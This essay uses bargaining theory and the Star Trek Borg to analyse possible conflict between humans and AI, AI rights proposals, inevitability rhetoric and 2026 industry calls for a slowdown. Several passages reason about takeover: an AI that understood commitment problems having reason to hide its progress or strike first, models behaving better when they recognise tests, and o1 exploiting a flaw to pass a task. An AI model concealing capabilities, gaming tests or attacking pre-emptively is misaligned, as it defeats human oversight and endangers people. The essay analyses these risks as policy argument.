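Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war between rational states, but doubts that it often does. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Probably nobody in 1870 considered having the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, but only custom and domestic politics prevented it. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible. The prize in a conflict with an AI would probably be easy to divide anyway, since energy, land and computer chips all come in units.

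Broken promises are a more serious problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People who live side by side for years can usually build trust by punishing small betrayals, but here the first betrayal kills the person who would punish it.

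The problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.3 this year, but 0.9 after next year's upgrade. The costs of fighting are still 10 for humans and 5 for the AI. The prize yields 10 a year, which is worth 100 in total if later years count for a little less than earlier ones. Fighting now is worth 60 to humans (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 25 to the AI (0.3 × 100 − 5), so both would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30 in the humans' favour.

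But the AI can't bind its future self to that split. After the upgrade, humans will gain nothing from war, so the AI will be able to demand everything and they will have to agree. The most it can offer in advance is all of the first year's 10. Humans can get 60 by fighting now or 10 by waiting, so they attack.

In this example the humans are the ones who refuse to negotiate, though nobody has lied or misjudged anyone's strength. Fearon points out that a declining power in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its progress or to strike first.

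Human governments have also refused to bargain with an enemy whose word they thought worthless. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon gives the example of the Allies in the Second World War, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not believe anyone could hold Hitler to a deal. He adds that long wars with this kind of mistrust often end in a negotiated settlement, which the theory has trouble explaining.

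### When the Borg do bargain

The Borg of 1990 refuse to negotiate mainly because they can take everything. The Collective loses very little in the battle at Wolf 359, and assimilation strengthens its position further. An ordinary conqueror can seize factories but must then pay or guard the people who know how to run them. The Borg take the knowledge and the labour too, so the Federation has almost nothing left to offer them.

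In later stories the writers changed the Borg's circumstances, and the Borg's behaviour changed too. These stories are a fair test of whether the definition distinguishes different kinds of refusal, though they can't show how a real AI would act.

In "I, Borg" (1992), the Enterprise rescues a young drone from a crash. Cut off from the Collective, he starts to talk with the crew, who name him Hugh. Picard plans to plant a puzzle in Hugh's mind that would destroy the Collective when he returns to it. To test him, Picard poses as Locutus and orders him to help assimilate the ship. Hugh refuses, and Picard gives up the plan. Until then, Picard himself had seen no point in talking. The crew never bargain with the Collective, but they can talk with a drone once he has a will of his own.

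"Descent" (1993) suggests that Borg who can converse may be little easier to negotiate with. Hugh's new sense of self has spread through his ship and left the drones unable to function together. Data's malicious brother Lore, another android, has taken charge of them and given them a cause. These Borg have names and opinions, and they attack people with enthusiasm. They can hold a conversation, but their goals are still incompatible with the Federation's.

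The Borg make their clearest bargain in "Scorpion" (1997), a two-part story in the series *Star Trek: Voyager*. Captain Kathryn Janeway's ship has to cross Borg territory to get home, and the Borg are losing a war against Species 8472, an enemy they can't assimilate. Janeway's crew have found a weapon that works against it. The ship's doctor, a hologram, holds the research. The Borg can't assimilate him, and the crew can delete him, so the Borg can't take the research by force. Without a deal, they face defeat in the war.

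Janeway and the Borg still nearly fail to agree because neither trusts the other. Janeway wants to hand over the weapon only after her ship has left Borg space, while the Borg want it at once. They settle on developing it together during the voyage. Her first officer, Chakotay, warns her with the fable of the scorpion that stings the animal carrying it across a river, though both will drown. He later tries to end the alliance. When Species 8472 retreats, the Borg's representative, Seven of Nine, declares the deal over and tries to take the ship. Janeway and Chakotay have prepared for this, and the crew cut Seven's link to the Collective and escape.

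Fearon's model offers a simpler explanation than the scorpion's nature in the fable. The same Collective that had been open to a deal stopped being open to one when the enemy left, because it no longer needed Janeway.

In the second season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2022), a strange Borg ship asks to join the Federation. Its Queen comes aboard a Starfleet ship and begins to seize control of the fleet, so Picard sets the ship to destroy itself. By the end of the season, he learns that she leads a separate Collective whose members joined willingly, and that she needed the fleet to shield the region from a disaster. The two sides could have reached an agreement from the start, but Picard could not tell whether her request was sincere.

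Fearon treats this kind of failure as a separate cause of war. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and sometimes by hiding it. Japan could not convince Russia of its army's quality before their war of 1904 without risking its plans for winning. AI poses a similar difficulty if, as some tests suggest, models behave better when they recognise a test, because people negotiating with a model would not know how it behaves otherwise.

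### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human offers often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks most people wrongly assume that ants have nothing worth buying, or that humans could simply take it. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, mend small cracks, or leave the kitchen when asked. Humans can get hardly any of this by force, since killing a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

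Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean a floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, so they might work for $5 a day. A colony of meat ants that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore sweep that floor for about $5 a day, while people charge around $35 an hour for light cleaning in the United States.

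People don't make deals with ants because they can't explain the terms, even when an offer as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. An AI would not have this trouble with people, and it wouldn't need to share all its ideas with them to do business.

AI models already talk to people all day, which rules out one of the four causes, at least as far as language goes. Whether they can keep promises is less certain. A copy of a model that starts each job afresh may have no record of what another copy agreed to, and the company may replace the model before the deal ends. A person negotiating with such a system may therefore not know who, if anyone, has made a commitment.

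Grace acknowledges a weakness in her argument. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas machines may eventually do everything that people can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that an AI could become very powerful before it had learned to do every human job. An AI might also force people to work, as human conquerors have done, if guarding them cost less than paying them.

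### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks being useful to a superintelligence would not be enough for humans to be spared. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is aimed at people who want to speed up AI development. Some of them argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished the essay from his Twitter posts.

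Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 0.000000045% of the sky, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the light they collect by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77 but may not do it, and superintelligences may likewise not leave the gap, even though they would lose so little light.

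The stranger might try to sell Arnault something instead. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he would get at least $77 worth of pleasure from it and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would likewise keep the Earth's share of sunlight if it could use that light to make more of what it wanted than people could offer in return.

Hopeful writers often reply with the law of comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. Two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one job can't be spent on another. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer named Alice who earns $1,000 an hour. She can do her taxes in half an hour, twice as fast as her accountant, Betty. But Alice could earn $500 in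 that half-hour, and Betty charges $300 to do the taxes, so Alice hires Betty.

Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage, and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns, but he objects that it assumes both sides go on existing. Betty needs food and a place to live. If Alice could take Betty's house and earn more from it than Betty's work is worth to her, the law would not protect Betty. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many owners found that the work no longer paid for the hay, and sent them to the glue factory. When Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

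Salib and Goldstein concede much of this. They argue that the outcome depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, every human it keeps alive uses up something it needs, and it does better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of advanced chips, keeping people alive doesn't use up what it needs, because nobody needs an AI chip to survive. The AI could then gain by hiring people to look after its machines and saving its chips for more valuable work. This would remain true however intelligent the AI became, as long as chips stayed scarce.

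The two sides agree about the economics but have different stages of AI development in mind. Chips are a plausible bottleneck for an AI that depends on today's factories, but one that can wrap the Sun in collectors has presumably learned to make its own chips and is looking for more energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but that would work only if the reactors gave it as much energy as it could use.

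Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would ever have enough. He argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent, because persistence helps solve them. In a test he cites, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model used a separate flaw to start the program and make it output the answer.

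That is fair evidence that training can produce great persistence on a task, and the incidents of 2026 add to it. It is much weaker evidence that a machine will want all the Sun's energy. Cheating rates also differ widely between current models, which suggests that developers have some control over what a model will do to complete a task. Yudkowsky would answer that one superintelligence without such restraint is enough to use up the sunlight.

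The essay's narrower claim is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky puts the energy needs of every living human body at about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A superintelligence that cared about people could keep them alive even in a smaller Solar System, but one that cared nothing for them would not have a reason to spare them just because doing so took little energy.

### Contracts with a machine that could attack

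Salib and Goldstein focus mostly on an earlier stage, when AI is roughly as capable as people and either side could win a war. They think current law gives both sides reason to attack. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the backing of courts and police. A misaligned AI therefore has little to lose by rebelling, and people who expect a rebellion have a strong reason to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein set out the choices as follows, with made-up payoffs.

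| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the highest combined payoff, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other also attacks. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

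A peace treaty would not help, because nobody could take the winner of a war to court for breaking it. On this view, a law against switching AIs off would not help much either, because people would lose money every time they obeyed it, and an AI would expect them to repeal it when the cost became high enough.

They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a war happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

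The sum leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. With their payoffs, trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A small chance at every trade that the other side will end the arrangement has the same effect as impatience. The payoffs are only illustrative, and frequent trades would help, but the argument depends heavily on patience and confidence in the future.

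Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from victory, each should trade only if it expects the other to do the same. An AI that expects to be attacked does better to attack. Fearon thought that states would seldom go to war for this reason alone, since two sides that both prefer peace can tell each other so. His gunslingers have a harder problem, because each would rather win by stealth than live in peace. Contracts could turn their problem into the first one, where both sides prefer peace, but only if the AI gains more from living alongside people than from getting rid of them.

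Salib and Goldstein also draw on research into trade and peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about groups that need each other and can hurt each other, but weaker evidence about a case where one group may soon be able to do without the other.

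Salib and Goldstein also cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which went after rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate their wealth. They use the example to show that property is little use to an AI without legal protection from violence. It is equally a warning to humans, who might one day be the wealthy and badly protected side.

The hardest problem for the proposal is AI's growing power. The AI would take some of its pay in computing time, which could make it stronger in the next round of bargaining. Powell counts bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power among the causes of war. Powell's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, which give whoever holds them an advantage in later disputes. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to trade, and they write that an "arbitrarily powerful" AI would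 have no reason to cooperate.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it a right to copy itself freely and a general right to privacy, since two sides that can't judge each other's strength are more likely to fight. People could also make an attack more harmful to the AI. One suggestion is an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power. In Fearon's terms, such a threat widens the bargaining range even if humans are bound to lose, provided the AI believes it and can't disable the system first.

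Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that giving AIs rights would only help them finance a later takeover. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the attack. This follows from the payoffs in their table, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If an AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, because it was cautious or because its training had mostly worked, giving it property could create a new danger.

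## How the Borg make a threat seem inevitable

According to an article in Technology and Society, the phrase "resistance is futile" appeared in the science fiction series *Space: 1999* and *Doctor Who* before the Borg made it a catchphrase for the adoption of new technology. People who apply the phrase to AI may mean that nobody can stop companies from building it, or that nobody could defeat it once it was built, and they often don't say which.

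### Arriving and losing

The arrival claim is that a technology will come whatever anyone does, and the defeat claim is that people will then lose to it.

Once email cost almost nothing to send, somebody was bound to send advertisements to millions of strangers, and it is hard to think of a law that would have prevented it. But junk email did not ruin email, because filters now catch most of it. All-out nuclear war is the opposite case. Everyone would almost certainly lose, because no country could protect its cities from a full-scale attack, but governments have so far avoided such a war.

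When people in the Borg stories hear "Resistance is futile," the cube is already overhead, so only their defeat is in doubt. It is still uncertain whether a misaligned superintelligence will ever arrive, so anyone who applies the line to AI assumes, without argument, that one will.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, came close to making both claims in a 2017 blog post about humans and machines merging. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merger fell between 2025 and 2075. He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, so he thought a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans might serve only as a "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a bigger one) and then fade away. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American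 Innovation, likens Altman's merger to the Borg. Altman gave two options, joining the machines or giving way to them, and did not mention the option of not building them.

### From a cold character to a certain defeat

The Borg's character seems to lead straight to the defeat claim. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can persuade the opponent to want something else.
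2. Nobody can buy it off.
3. It adapts to every defence.
4. Therefore it wins.

Influenza satisfies all three premises. Nobody can reason with the virus or pay it to leave, and it changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. It kills hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year. But it hasn't defeated humanity, because the harm it can do is limited and people adapt too. The argument also needs the premise that the opponent is strong enough and learns fast enough to win before anyone finds a way to stop it.

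That missing premise is about ability, and the Borg's coldness doesn't support it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence would outwit people, who would get no second try after losing. If they are right, a charming, talkative machine with the wrong aims would be as dangerous as a silent one.

The stated premises are also open to doubt. An opponent's goals can change without argument. Hugh, the drone the Enterprise rescued, refused an order to help assimilate the ship after spending time away from the Collective. Developers change an AI model's behaviour by retraining it, although the results are imperfect and a more capable model might resist. Whether an opponent will accept a deal depends on what it could seize without one, and the Borg bargained with Janeway when they were losing a war.

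The Borg can adapt to an attack only if they survive it. Data had to send the sleep command only once, so they had no chance to adapt to it. Splice Today's *human and non human powers* considers the idea that accelerating technology always overwhelms the slower adaptation of living things. It offers Species 8472, the enemy that drove the Borg to bargain, as an apparent exception. The Borg also adapt by assimilating others, and this can hurt them. In "Endgame" (2001), the last *Voyager* story, an older Janeway carries a disease into the Collective by letting the Queen assimilate her.

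The Borg keep losing. When they capture Picard in a 1990 story, he promises to resist with his last ounce of strength, and they answer that strength is irrelevant (quoted by the Prindle Institute). By the end, Picard is free and their ship is destroyed. They lose again in *First Contact* and "Endgame", and Seven of Nine, like Picard, recovers her own mind. These defeats don't show that people would beat a real machine, since the Borg have conquered many species off screen and a television series has to keep its main characters alive. But viewers who think of the Borg as unbeatable have remembered what the Borg say better than how the stories end.

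Telling people that resistance is futile helps an attacker. People who are sure they will lose may not fight, and the prediction then comes true with little effort from the attacker.

### The Borg Complex

The technology and culture writer L. M. Sacasas noticed that people, like the Borg, tell others that resistance is futile, but they are talking about resistance to technology. In June 2012 he read a *Washington Post* article by Lisa Miller, which argued that technology was good for religion and that religion would have to adapt. Its tone irritated him more than its content, and he gave that tone a name in *The Borg Complex*, a post on his blog The Frailest Thing. He remarked that people with a Borg Complex are condescending, whereas the Borg are coolly indifferent.

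In a guide that he posted on The Frailest Thing in March 2013, Sacasas applied the term to people who work on technology or comment on it and who claim, or simply take for granted, that resisting it is futile. He listed eight symptoms, which may appear singly or together. Someone with a Borg Complex

1. makes grand claims for a technology without supporting them;
2. uses "Luddite" as a casual insult, with no regard for history;
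3. mentions real concerns, then dismisses them;
4. treats caution as nostalgia;
5. states flatly that everyone will have to adapt;
6. predicts a bleak future for those who refuse;
7. shows contempt for the cultural achievements of the past;
8. brings up earlier fears only to brush aside present ones.

Axbom has since applied the list to AI. He points out that the original Luddites were protesting what machines did to their working conditions and the quality of goods, so "Luddite" usually fails as an insult. He also adds newer examples, such as the reassurance that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use, which dismisses current faults by promising that they will be fixed.

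Sacasas collected his own examples. Phil Libin, who ran the software company Evernote, had tried Google Glass, which are glasses with a small display. He made a "firm prediction" that in as little as three years it would seem barbaric to look at the world without such a display. Nathan Harden wrote that half of America's roughly 4,500 colleges would close within fifty years and that nothing could stop it. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, expected machines to take over 70 percent of today's occupations before the end of the century.

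In *The Borg Complex Case Files*, also on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas compares possible reasons for these predictions. Libin had a commercial interest, since Evernote was spending time planning for the glasses. Kelly believes that technology develops with a will of its own. Such views are forms of technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history. Sacasas also lists apathy and a supposedly hard-nosed common sense as possible reasons. A person may think resistance futile and be delighted, resigned or furious about it, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone and thinks nothing can be done also has a Borg Complex.

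Sacasas concedes that the diagnosis does not refute the prediction. An enthusiast for electricity in 1890 could have shown all eight symptoms and still been right. In The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex Case Files 2*, he answers a reader's question about one of his cases, "Is he wrong?", with "maybe". He gives two reasons for doubt. People remember the predictions that came true and forget the rest, which makes success look more certain than it was. And a prediction may come true only because enough people believed it and stopped arguing.

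His examples have fared differently. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015, about two years after Libin's prediction, and most people still wear ordinary glasses or none. Harden's deadline is in the 2060s. AI has made Kelly's forecast look less outlandish than it did in 2013. The symptoms would not have helped anyone tell these cases apart, because they describe how people talk about a technology rather than what it can do.

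### Manufactured inevitability

Sacasas returned to the subject when companies began to promote AI, in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an issue of his newsletter The Convivial Society. He finds it curious that some people who call AI inevitable also use their wealth and power to make sure everyone adopts it. He thinks they would not need to if they were as confident as they sound. He calls this "manufactured inevitability", alluding to *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book about the news media.

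Sacasas's main examples are universities. Ohio State required students to use AI as part of an "AI Fluency" initiative, and Purdue made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. Sacasas notes that universities stand to receive substantial funding from AI companies. He also mentions search results and software updates that add AI functions users didn't ask for. Once AI is everywhere, people conclude that its spread was inevitable, even though people chose each of these steps.

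The examples are good evidence that institutions can make adopting AI look less optional than it is, but weaker evidence that they do so in bad faith. A builder who is certain that a town will grow still hurries to buy land there, and a university may honestly believe that its graduates will need AI at work. The examples also concern the use of existing products, and a student in Ohio who refuses to use a chatbot does not delay the development of superintelligence.

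Sacasas draws the moral side of his case from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later criticized his own field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". People who believe that nobody can stop something need not feel responsible for helping it along, but Weizenbaum wrote that "in fact there are actors".

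Weizenbaum had heard a university officer defend an unpopular decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done. Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. On this view, an engineer who thinks a project is wrong should refuse to work on it even if a colleague will take the job. The argument doesn't depend on whether refusals ever stop a technology, so it would hold even if the technology were certain to arrive. Weizenbaum thought the courage to refuse was hardest to find in small matters, where people fear for their careers. He addressed his appeal mainly to teachers of computer science.

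Sacasas adds that people do not share responsibility equally. A chief executive has far more influence over the direction of AI than an office worker whose employer has just installed it, and talk of inevitability hides that difference.

### Who gains from the prophecy

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI companies gain money and authority from the belief that superintelligence is coming, and that this belief helps bring it about. O'Sullivan lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, and Noema magazine published his essay in December 2025.

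O'Sullivan argues that forecasts about AI make themselves more likely to come true by attracting resources. Companies say that machines as capable as people are near, and journalists treat each improvement as a step towards them. Investors then put in money, researchers move to where the money is, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are left short of money and people, so there are fewer alternatives to the future the companies predict. He also objects to the vocabulary, because treating "alignment" as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, when people might first ask whether anyone should build it.

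Some evidence suggests that the assumption has reached lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the United States Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, and finds that industry witnesses often presented AI's development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, too, treated attempts to pause AI as unfeasible. He shared the industry's premise, but the transcripts can't show where he got it.

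*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks for the same assumption in essays by Altman and Amodei. In 2024 Altman summed up the history of computing as people learning to melt sand, add impurities and run energy through the result until it could produce AI. The paper objects that this makes a long series of human choices look like a natural process. Yet Altman also wrote that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and people could presumably withhold that will.

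O'Sullivan is persuasive about who profits, but a prediction can still be right when someone profits from it. He also complains that people have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That complaint is much less convincing now. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

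The essay is more useful on what people could do instead. O'Sullivan points to unions that have negotiated limits on management by algorithm, and to indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a resource under collective control. He suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI such as facial recognition, and requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. He adds that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He presents these as ways to escape the talk of extinction, but many people who fear extinction also want safety requirements and international agreements.

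### When a race needs no rhetoric

Sacasas thinks that talk of inevitability is the main force behind the adoption of AI, and that the logic of an arms race makes it worse. But the arms race could just as easily be the main force. Two rivals may each keep going because they fear the other, even if neither has ever heard that AI is inevitable.

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives made-up payoffs for A, and B's are the mirror image. In the right-hand column, if either country races, there is a 20% chance that the machine escapes control and both countries get −10 instead.

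| | A's payoff if racing is safe | A's payoff with a 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | 1.2 |
| B races alone | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.2 |

If racing is safe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the humans and the AI in Salib and Goldstein's table. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

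With the risk of disaster included, A now does better by holding back if B also holds back (3 rather than 1.2). If B races, A still does better by racing (−1.2 rather than −2), because the danger exists either way and holding back would also leave A behind. A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that B will.

Each side's beliefs about the other therefore decide the outcome. If two governments are each convinced that the other will never stop, both will race, and each will see its belief confirmed. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Sacasas had in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) similarly argues that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

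*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) answers the claim that China will build superintelligence if the West doesn't. If Westerners can see that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, it argues, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy itself. That would move both countries into the right-hand column, but each must also believe that the other has seen the danger, and have some way to check that it is holding back. The perceived risk has to be high enough too. With the payoffs in the table, a country that puts the chance of disaster below about 7% would still prefer to race alone.

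### What company leaders said in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei described the coming of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In the same essay he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that the recipe is simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back.

By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in its own development and by the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he now believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

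Others agreed surprisingly quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timeline for Saturday, September 12. Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman endorsed the idea at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

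None of the four proposed stopping development. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and that progress will still seem fast. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Altman as saying progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI had gone a little further days earlier, when it promised in a statement to support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop".

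Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, but not because they thought it impossible. Zuckerberg argued it was unnecessary because customers won't want agents that disobey them. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports him saying that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else. Huang thought a company should pause if its product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

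Zuckerberg's argument works best when the harm falls on the customer. In the July attack, the victim was another company, which had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents and could not have taken its business elsewhere. Zuckerberg also pointed to legal liability, which covers outsiders, but only after the damage is done and only if the liable company survives to pay for it.

The objection about China is closer to the arrival claim. David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly accepts this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that projects there would pull ahead if democracies slowed any more. On this view, democracies can choose their pace within that limit, and an agreement with China would let them slow down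 further.

American law may be another obstacle. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Within days, plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit against four companies over the plan to slow down. In *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, Constantin (2026) points out that the plaintiffs made much the same argument as Zuckerberg, who had cited competition as a reason to stay out.

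These statements are strong evidence that people can change the pace of AI, because they come from those who set it, and because Altman accepted that slowing down would have significant downsides. They are weaker evidence that the pace will change. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for rules that would protect them from competitors. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant.

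### The case for a halt

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that three rival camps all present AI's path as inevitable. People who warn of extinction then ask for centralised control, people who want to speed AI up reject regulation, and some of AI's academic critics consider reform futile.

That description does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe about as strongly as anyone that a superintelligence would defeat us, but reject the claim that its arrival is inevitable. The title of their book begins with "if". They argue that no one can build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, so governments should agree to stop everyone from trying. Senator Bernie Sanders has also pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. None of them would have reason to ask for these measures if they thought resistance was futile.

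Borretti makes the fullest case that a halt is possible. He begins by arguing that almost anything may happen eventually, including human extinction, but that this doesn't mean people should bring it about now, just as the certainty of dying someday is no reason to die today. A claim of inevitability should therefore include a number of years, so that one can ask who would have to act within that time and whether anyone could stop them.

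Borretti argues that very few people would have to act to contain AI. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring from the same small group of researchers. He says nuclear weapons once looked harder to contain, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, and even North Korea managed to build one. Berkowitz counts four leading AI companies, and Borretti himself includes China in the race. But his point still holds, because an industry that depends on enormous data centres is easier to find and regulate than one that could work in a basement.

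Borretti also answers the argument that nobody gives up a technology worth trillions. He says rich countries have stifled many valuable things with regulation, and his main example is nuclear power. He exaggerates when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere, since many countries run reactors. But slow permits and high costs did hold nuclear power back in several rich countries, which is enough to show that a technology's economic value doesn't guarantee its adoption.

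He is less fair to his allies. He complains that many AI safety researchers consider superintelligence inevitable, and wonderful if it goes right, and quotes Soares calling an aligned superintelligence the best way to turn the universe's resources into flourishing. The quotation shows that Soares would like to have such a machine one day, but not that he thinks it is inevitable or that anyone should try to build it now.

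A halt also has to cover research on algorithms, not just hardware. Suppose that the computing power used to train the best models grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms make it three times as effective, which is close to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The combined gain is 13.5-fold a year. If a treaty froze computing power but let research on algorithms continue, the gain would fall to threefold, and a dangerous level of ability would take about twelve years to reach instead of five. The delay would be shorter if AI systems were already speeding up the research.

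## The argument that fiction is not evidence

The arguments about bargaining, racing and halting require no knowledge of *Star Trek*, but many people come to the subject with a film already in mind. More than half the time, when Yudkowsky tried to introduce advanced AI, the first reply he heard was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He explained what was wrong with this in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on the website Read the Sequences.

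Generalising from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented. Yudkowsky, who is well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, objects to films about hostile machines because they direct attention to the wrong dangers, not because he wants to reassure people.

The people he criticises can reasonably reply that nobody claims *The Matrix* is true, and that it seems wasteful to ignore science fiction writers, who have spent a long time imagining the future.

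### Stories without probabilities

The Borg's writers, like all screenwriters, had to keep an audience interested, which a forecaster doesn't have to do. Yudkowsky quotes a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film where humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

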